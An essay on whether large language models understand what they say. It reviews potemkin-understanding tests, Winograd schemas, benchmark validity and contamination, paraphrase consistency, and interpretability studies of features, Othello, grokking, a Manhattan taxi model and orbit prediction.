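A game theory exam contains perhaps twenty of the countless possible questions, yet most teachers accept the result as good evidence of whether a student understands the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why such a small sample is usually enough. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in a vast number of ways, but in practice they do so in only a few, and each misunderstanding leads to consistent errors. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define the word wrongly, write middle lines that are too long and reject correct haikus, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

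MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that exams do not always reflect students' true abilities and that they favour people who are good at exams. A language model's score is even harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on understanding, a statistical trick or rote repetition.

### Keystone sets

Mancoridis and colleagues express the reasoning behind exams as a formal condition. X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, for instance possible definitions of "haiku" and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold, which includes f* and the usual human mistakes. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which this holds:

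if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Every human misunderstanding leads to a wrong judgment of at least one string in S, so anyone who judges all of them correctly must have the right interpretation. Suppose people hold only the first three interpretations in this table.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | valid | invalid | invalid |
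| "The pattern is 5-8-5" | invalid | valid | invalid |
| "Any poem of three lines" | valid | valid | valid |
| An imaginary model's | valid | invalid | valid |

The 5-8-5 poem is enough to test a person and is therefore a keystone set by itself, because only someone with the correct interpretation rejects it. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone set, because people who accept any three-line poem also get it right. The imaginary model passes the test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, but it then accepts the 4-4-4 poem, and no person in the example would give both answers.

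The conclusion about a person rests on two premises: the person's answers agree with f* on S, and their interpretation belongs to F_h. An examiner testing a model can check only the first. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models can hold. If F_l is a subset of F_h, the second premise is also true of models, and the keystone set is a valid test for them. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model may answer every keystone question correctly even though its interpretation f differs from f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call each string that such a model gets wrong a potemkin. A model with a misunderstanding that no person shares may still happen to get a keystone question wrong, but the examiner did not choose the questions to catch that misunderstanding.

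A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of questions from an exam should get about 95 percent on other questions of the same kind. But the score may not predict how well the model uses the concept in other ways, which is usually what people set the exam to find out.

The framework requires f to match f* on every string, so a single slip counts as a misunderstanding, and no real person meets that standard. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition is more realistic because it sets a passing grade and allows a few ridiculous answers.

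### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by taking a correct definition as the keystone, then checking whether models could use the concept they had defined. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time.

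Each model then did three kinds of task. In classification, it labeled an example as an instance of the concept or not. In generation, it produced an example that met extra conditions, such as a theme of friendship and the word "gravity". In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by filling the gap in an incomplete haiku. The results cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

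| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of figures differ for classification because it is a yes-or-no task, where guessing is right half the time. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that 1 means no better than guessing. Generation and editing have no such chance level, so their reported rates are plain error rates. The models therefore erred least often in classification, although its reported rate is the highest.

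In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it did not rhyme. A person who could give that explanation would be very unlikely to make that mistake. Some failures in game theory are less strange, because the prompts required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and, often, no repeated numbers. Even someone who understands Pareto optimality might need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but each had at most nine of them. On psychological biases, no model failed more than 27 percent of its generation tasks. Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the overall rate for editing mostly reflects that field.

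A correct definition alone may be too weak a test, since teachers often want to see students use a formula before giving them credit for understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter tests that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only slightly better on ten further questions.

### Models that disagree with themselves

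A model that fails these tasks might have a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or it might have conflicting ideas. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, and then asked the same model in a separate query whether its own output was an instance. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did so in 2 percent or less. The average was 11 percent. (The published scores are again twice as high.)

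A second procedure uses this self-checking in place of human markers. A model answers a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. If the answer is right, the model writes five related questions and answers them. It then grades its own answers, along with versions to which it has deliberately added a subtle error. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The reported potemkin rate was 0.62, which means about 31 percent of the grades were unexpected.

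Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and if it approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. But people who understand a subject also make careless mistakes, so the procedure more plausibly gives a lower bound on mistakes than on misunderstanding.

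### The missing human control group

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They present errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they selected these examples, which therefore cannot show how often such errors occur. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. The post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, but nobody has measured how often people would fail.

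The omission matters more here than in most studies of models, because the framework depends on models misunderstanding concepts in ways that people don't. If many people who can define Pareto optimality also fail to construct the three-by-three table, the definition is not a keystone, and the models' failures do not show a nonhuman kind of misunderstanding.

Using a concept can also require knowledge that isn't needed to define it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about questions on other people's mental states. It defines the gap as accuracy on questions about what someone believes or feels, minus accuracy on questions about what that person will do as a result. Predicting behaviour also takes common sense and knowledge of causes, so a positive gap does not prove that the model misunderstood the belief. A gap near zero is ambiguous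 too, because the model could be equally good or equally bad at both kinds of question.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models from 2026, but newer studies have looked for related gaps. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. They expected models to recognise the correct definitions, which had probably been in the training data, and to miss the subtle errors. Most of the five models they tested did the opposite, catching the false definitions but rejecting many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient, often noticing a problem and accepting the definition anyway.

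These results don't clearly show a lack of understanding. One false definition describes an ontology as the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which a reader could reject as odd English without knowing any software engineering. A model might also reject a correct definition because the standard's wording is terse.

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell which causes mattered, an ability that James Woodward's account of understanding emphasises. In one example, a program manages proposed code changes. On the first day, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the program moves the change to review, a step that requires both. On the second day, the tests fail, nobody approves, and the program puts the change on hold. Neither input affected this second step, because the program's rules allow no other step out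 of review. Given complete rules of this kind, DeepSeek-R1 simulated 96.0 percent of steps correctly but identified the necessary inputs in only 32.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6 and 32.8 percent.

Identifying causes is harder than simulation because it requires working out what would have happened under other inputs, so people would probably show part of the gap too. Training small models on such problems narrowed the gap considerably. The trained models also improved on some of the hardest questions in other causal benchmarks, which suggests they learned more than the format of the test.

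*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), in which models try to work out the laws of simulated worlds, provides the closest parallel to defining a concept without being able to use it. In five failed runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code that did not implement the reasoning it had stated. GPT-5.5 had no failures of that kind and more often failed to consider the right sort of law.

### Winograd schemas and word cues

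The Winograd schema challenge seemed to require understanding, but it disappointed researchers. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A typical item gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so any strategy that ignores this word, such as choosing the nearest noun, is right exactly half the time. Levesque argued that the test would be easier to mark than Turing's imitation game and harder to cheat on.

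*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how systems improved on the challenge. At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In May 2019 a pretrained model reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 percent. Kocijan and colleagues, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to develop the challenge, concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system can reason with common sense, let alone that it is intelligent.

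This is partly because some sentences contained cues. In one schema, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" either removed or repaired. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* points out that a large set of training text will contain many more mentions of roofs being repaired than trees. Levesque had tried to exclude such associations. For example, his rules banned a sentence about whether a racecar or a school bus was going fast, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. But the rules did not say which texts to check, and a model can pick up associations too weak for an author to notice.

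Tests of inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, had the same weakness. BERT's reliance on the word "not" was one example. Another came from a widely used training set, in which the second sentence usually follows if all its words appear in the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen wrote pairs for which this rule fails, similar to "The judge behind the lawyer laughed" and "The lawyer laughed". BERT did well on the ordinary test but got most of these pairs wrong.

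### What current benchmarks measure

Such flaws matter more because many benchmark makers do not check construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 48 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same article.

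Bean and colleagues also give an example of a borrowed test that can mislead. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on the exam does not predict how well the model would handle larger numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked benchmarks' capability labels against results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. For most capabilities, benchmarks with the same label did not show this greater similarity. In a subset of benchmarks with several answer formats, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

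A benchmark for social bias called BBQ shows how this can happen. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other tests of bias did. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that one general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks and that they did not remove its effect. The benchmarks may therefore still measure something, but the results show that a label such as "comprehension" is weak evidence of what that is.

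Errors by a strong model can be just as ambiguous. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that some widely used physics evaluations were broken and that models had almost reached the maximum score on leading benchmarks. It then examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol usually missed. In one, the model correctly found the symmetry factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model added their reciprocals. Physicists normally divide by these factors, so the model apparently did the familiar calculation instead of the one requested. This could be a failure to understand physics or a failure to read the question.

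### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when the training data included the test questions or close variants of them. Unlike the conversations in Ned Block's machine, the answers to a few thousand published questions are easy to memorise. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and report that several models scored markedly lower on new problems of the same kind written by researchers. As with held-out text, developers can also gradually tune their models to a benchmark without training on its questions.

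Checking for memorisation requires indirect evidence. The bugs in *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing distributed software, all have published fixes that models may have seen. Of 204 successful repairs by AI agents, 44 shared no line with the published fix and 53 were very similar to it. Similarity is weak evidence of memorisation, since a small bug may have only one sensible repair. Memorisation should also make older bugs and bugs in popular projects easier to repair, because more text about them exists. The correlation between a fix's date and the success rate was −0.109, which is consistent with memorisation but very weak. The correlation between a project's popularity and the success rate was 0.014.

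Another approach is to test models on an invented subject. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described worlds with unfamiliar laws in everyday language and had models infer the rules, state them precisely and make predictions. In one world, force is proportional to velocity rather than acceleration, and another follows Aristotle's mechanics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in each of these two worlds, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. In that third world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When they reviewed work that contained an error, they reported no error at least two-thirds of the time.

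These results suggest that the models can work out part of an unfamiliar theory but have trouble setting aside what they learned in training. Memorisation cannot explain all their successes, though, because at least one of their answers could not have been in any training text. Zhang also mentions that in May 2026 an OpenAI model constructed a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

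### The same question in different words

Someone who understands a question should give the same answer when it is reworded. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turn this into two conditions: a model's distribution of answers should stay the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its intent, and it should change when the intent does. The second condition matters because a model that always gave the same reply would satisfy the first.

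They measure how closely a model meets these conditions by splitting the variation in its answers into shares due to intent, phrasing, and repetition of an identical prompt. Suppose a user asks for the cost of a trip. For three days, the model's estimates are $400 with one phrasing and $600 with another. For a week, they are $1,000 and $1,200. The averages for the two intents are $500 and $1,100, each $300 from the overall average, so the variance due to intent is 300² = 90,000. Within each intent, the answers are $100 from their average, so the variance due to phrasing is 100² = 10,000. If the model always gives the same answer to an identical prompt, 90 percent of the variation comes from intent and 10 percent from phrasing.

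Kunievsky and Evans got natural rewordings of prompts by translating them through a series of dissimilar languages and back into English. In five models from the Llama and Gemma families, the share of variation in answers due to intent was usually larger in the bigger models, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Bigger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. The shares due to intent, phrasing and variation among answers to the same prompt add up to one, so the first two can both rise only if the third falls.

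The test needs no answer key, which makes it useful where nobody agrees on the right answer, but a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which could answer every rewording of a question about 2023 with the same outdated figure. They also define intent in an unusual way. A question about a coin toss and one about whether a random number is positive share an intent if both call for "1" or "0" with equal probability. A model could therefore pass by recognising which answer the user wants without understanding what either question is about.

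People's answers also change with wording, so a fair test has to compare models with people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people and models on reworded moral scenarios and found that the models' answers did not consistently match people's. The models it tested, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are now old.

### Whether harder tests move the goalposts

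People who credit models with understanding often complain that whenever a model passes a test, critics decide the test never measured understanding and propose a harder one, so no result could change their minds. The complaint has some merit for Winograd schemas, whose inventors promoted them as a test of understanding before machines solved them.

Other critics had objected from the start, years before any system did well on the challenge. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that it would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. After a talk in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's authors whether success on it would by itself convince them that a system was intelligent.

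We have good reason to replace a test when separate evidence shows that systems can pass it without understanding, as with the repaired roof or the word "not", but not merely because a machine has passed it. We should be equally careful with tests that make models look worse than they are, such as physics benchmarks with faulty marking.

Failing a harder test is also little evidence of a lack of understanding if people who understand the subject would fail it too. Zhang cites a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to give an AI system everything known before 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. Success would be extraordinary evidence of understanding, but almost every physicist would fail. The potemkin tasks are far easier, and testing a few dozen volunteers who can define the 32 concepts would be enough to estimate how much of the models' 40 percent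 failure rate is specific to models.

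## Looking for understanding inside the network

If LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, and EQUATION, the formula, give the same answers, you can't tell them apart by asking questions, but you can see the difference at once by reading the programs. A neural network is much harder to read than a line of algebra, but researchers can record every number inside it while it runs, change some of those numbers and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

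A network processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. One can treat a list of 1,600 activations as a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a topic. They call these features. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some property from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

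score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a direction and b is a constant. A positive score means that the property is present. In an intervention, researchers change the activations themselves and see whether the output changes.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz take understanding to mean grasping connections, and they sort such findings into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. Their main example for each tier dates from 2023 or 2024 and uses a model that is either tiny or long out of date.

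### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are hard to isolate because a network represents more of them than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, a signal of strength 1 along the first also registers as 0.5 along the second. To separate the features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's activations using only a few units at a time from a very large set. Ideally, each unit then stands for one feature.

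The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for this bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then tried steering, or setting a feature's strength by hand. They held this one at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answered that it had none, but under steering it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

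Steering shows that the feature affects what the model writes. It shows less about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, because steering pushes it higher than any ordinary text does. Some of the best evidence for concepts comes from the range of things that activate a feature. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature for eyes, reported in 2025, that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to program code that draws eyes. A model that only counted which words occur together would be unlikely to group these.

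### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds a square now. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on only such lists. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from the training data. A quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

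Li's team trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. A complex probe might itself do some of the reconstruction, so it remained uncertain whether the model represented the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they were trained to classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

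Both teams also changed the model's internal record of a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using the record. Nanda's team saw signs that it relied on the record less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. Later work found such rules elsewhere in the network, including one that updated certain squares only after a move to A4 with particular neighbouring squares occupied.

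### From memorised sums to a rule

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. In another 2023 study, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on some of the possible sums without telling it the rule. It soon got all the training sums right but failed on the others, like a student who had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

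The researchers worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w = 2πk/113, where k sets how fast the circle turns. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. One circle is not enough, because neighbouring answers score almost as well. The network combined five circles, but two are enough to show how this helps:

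| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 14, but it puts 13 and 30 at nearly the same point, because 17 steps at that speed come to almost exactly three full turns. The slow circle rules out 30.

The researchers disabled either this mechanism or everything else in the network at different points in training. They found that the rule had formed gradually while the score on unseen sums was still low, and that the score jumped only when the network discarded its memorised answers. The network discarded them because the training penalised large weights, and without some such pressure towards simplicity the networks did not grok. This is a clear case of a network replacing memorised answers with a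 rule, but the task had a short exact rule and the training method favoured finding it.

### Several methods at once

Studies of larger models have found similar mechanisms, usually several working together. In 2025 Anthropic traced how a Claude 3.5 model adds 36 and 59. One pathway computed an approximate sum of around 92, others computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found a mechanism that compares the number of characters written so far with the length of a line to determine where the line should break. It compares them by rotating one representation relative to the other, rather like the circles in modular addition.

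A model can also have a good mechanism but rely on a worse one. Beckmann and Queloz describe 2025 studies that tested models on logical arguments. The models had a circuit, a group of components that work together, for judging whether a conclusion follows. Other parts of the models responded to whether the statements were plausible, and often overrode the circuit. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if one of its premises was absurd, such as "all vegetation is an institution".

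Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Another 2025 study, which separated weights that matter for many kinds of input from weights that matter for only a few, supports this view. Removing the second group damaged word-for-word recitation and factual recall but left logical reasoning largely intact. So a model may understand one question and have memorised the answer to another, and finding a good circuit does not show how often the model relies on it.

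### A taxi model and its map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a model could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on routes, each listing a starting point, a destination and turns such as "N, NW, E". One model trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.

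A model can pass the most obvious test, whether its next turn is legal, while having learned little about the game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

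They therefore added two tests based on longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any series of turns that can follow one can also follow the other. The compression score measures how well a model follows this rule. If two routes end in different places, some series of turns will be possible after one but not the other. The distinction score (recall) measures how many of these the model identifies. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

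| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded, but all three models were nearly perfect by the usual standard. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

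Detours exposed the weakness. Without them, the model trained on shortest routes completed 99 percent of its trips legally. This fell to 69 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The random-walk model was much more robust, completing 74 percent of trips when three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random, and 51 percent when the replacements were the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability.

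Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map, although the earlier results had seemed to show that none of the models had a coherent one. Each intersection had its own direction in the activations, and at 99.6 percent of intersections these directions gave the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy. Probes also correctly predicted where a street led for 89 percent of the moves tested.

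To test whether the model used this map, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination, but requiring different moves. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct move from the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so only 8 percent of the time when they used the directions of random intersections.

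Beckmann and colleagues found that the model's routes implied such a strange map because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. The directions that represent different intersections overlap, and a signal for one registers about two-thirds as strongly for its nearest neighbour. The signal for the true position became weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. This situation hardly ever occurred in training but was much more common in the tests. When the true position's signal was weak, a wrong intersection could have the strongest signal, and the model would choose a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was.

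When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of the correct position after every move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success with detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. This suggests that the model performs poorly in large part because it loses track of its position, but either something else is also wrong or the correction was too crude to fix everything.

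In the two models trained on shortest routes, the same method located the taxi reliably at only 13 and 17 percent of intersections. The 2024 verdict therefore seems wrong about the random-walk model's map but right, as far as anyone has found, about the other two. All three models had nearly perfect scores for legal next turns.

### Orbits without Newton's law

The next experiment tested whether a model had learned a scientific law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the Sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. To see whether the model was more like Kepler or Newton,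 the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, which means they trained it further on a small set of new examples. A model that already relied on something like Newton's law should need only a few.

The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions for each of five groups of solar systems. It found five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers ran the search on predictions from a simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the right law every time.

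This comparison was not quite fair, because a planet's path in these simulations does not depend on its own mass, so no model could work out the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tested the model on our own solar system, rescaling the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered, and the model did badly there too.

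A more basic objection is that predicting orbits may not require Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the original model was handicapped because it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and never fully learned which tokens were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their own models continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and varied how many past positions a model could see.

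| Past positions visible | How well a probe could read the forces (R²) | How well a probe could read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. With only two positions, the models calculated something very close to Newton's forces. With 100, they fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, and predicted better because small errors in single positions mattered less. The models that predicted better were therefore further from Newton's method. They had still found a real regularity, and on the view that understanding requires some true connections but not the deepest ones, they understood something about orbits. They would need Newton's law to handle a new kind of problem, such as a rocket that fires its engine halfway round its orbit.

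Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned Othello models to write out the board. The boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real board. They concluded that the models tend to group boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, alongside the map. The grouping made the model more reliable, because when it confused two intersections, the turn it chose was usually legal at both. Othello training also helped with a task other than predicting moves. A transformer trained on Othello could learn to tell which colour had more discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch.

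### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also give the same output for every possible input and still be organised differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied very small networks that each draw a single picture. The input is a pixel's position and the output is its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" images by picking the ones they liked from a set of 15, which the program then used to make new variations. The researchers then used ordinary training to get a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull.

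Each unit inside such a network also produces a picture, which shows how the network builds up the skull. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early, and separate units handle features such as the mouth and eyes. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Varying one weight at a time could open the mouth or make the skull wink in the bred network, but produced meaningless distortions in the trained one.

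Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network does the same job separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They argue that such a network will be worse at learning and at producing anything new. The two skull networks are a problem for the pragmatic view that looking inside a network adds nothing if its behaviour is right. No test of their output could tell them apart, but their internal organisation can be used to predict how each will respond to change.

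It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The bred network produced its skull only after people had chosen a long series of other pictures, so the two networks differ in their whole history as well as in training method. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a model from 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. This is consistent with the model having separate mechanisms for adding different things, but one old model's mistake is weak evidence, and the output alone cannot show what caused it.

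### What probes and interventions can show

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a probe could read the forces fairly well even from the models that fitted ellipses. Some information is present even before training. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of intersections from the taxi model with an R² of 0.988, but the same method reached 0.534 on an untrained network. They add that they have not shown the trained model uses these coordinates. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since some of the features they find may be statistical accidents.

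A failed probe is not conclusive either, because researchers can only look for what they have thought of. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because they looked for black and white pieces. The method works best where the answer is already known, as Newton's law is for orbits. Nobody has a list of the quantities that a model of contract law or grief should contain.

Interventions are stronger evidence because they test what the model does with the information. The layer where information is easiest to read may not be the best one for changing it. In the taxi model, position was easiest to read at layer 18, but teleporting worked best at layer 11. Directions taken from trained probes moved the taxi at most 59 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for directions calculated from average activations. A failed intervention may therefore only mean that the researchers chose the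 wrong layer or direction. Successful interventions also need a control, such as the random intersections in the teleporting test, because a large enough change to a network will alter its output whatever the direction represents.

Even a complete account of a network's mechanism would not settle whether it understands, because people would still have to decide what counts as understanding. The random-walk taxi model has an accurate map but sometimes gets its position on the map wrong. Someone who thinks understanding consists in having the right internal model can say that it understands the streets, but there is a weaker case for saying so if understanding consists in abilities. The same is true of a student whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. Whether Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 shows understanding is also open to dispute. It is not the single rule taught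 in school, but many people who understand addition also check a sum by its rough size and its last digit.

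## The argument that predicting text requires understanding

Researchers have looked for world models in only a few networks, most of them small, and nobody could check every new model for a world model of every subject it writes about. Many people in AI argue that a model that predicts text well enough must understand it, so a low prediction loss is evidence of understanding even without such a check.

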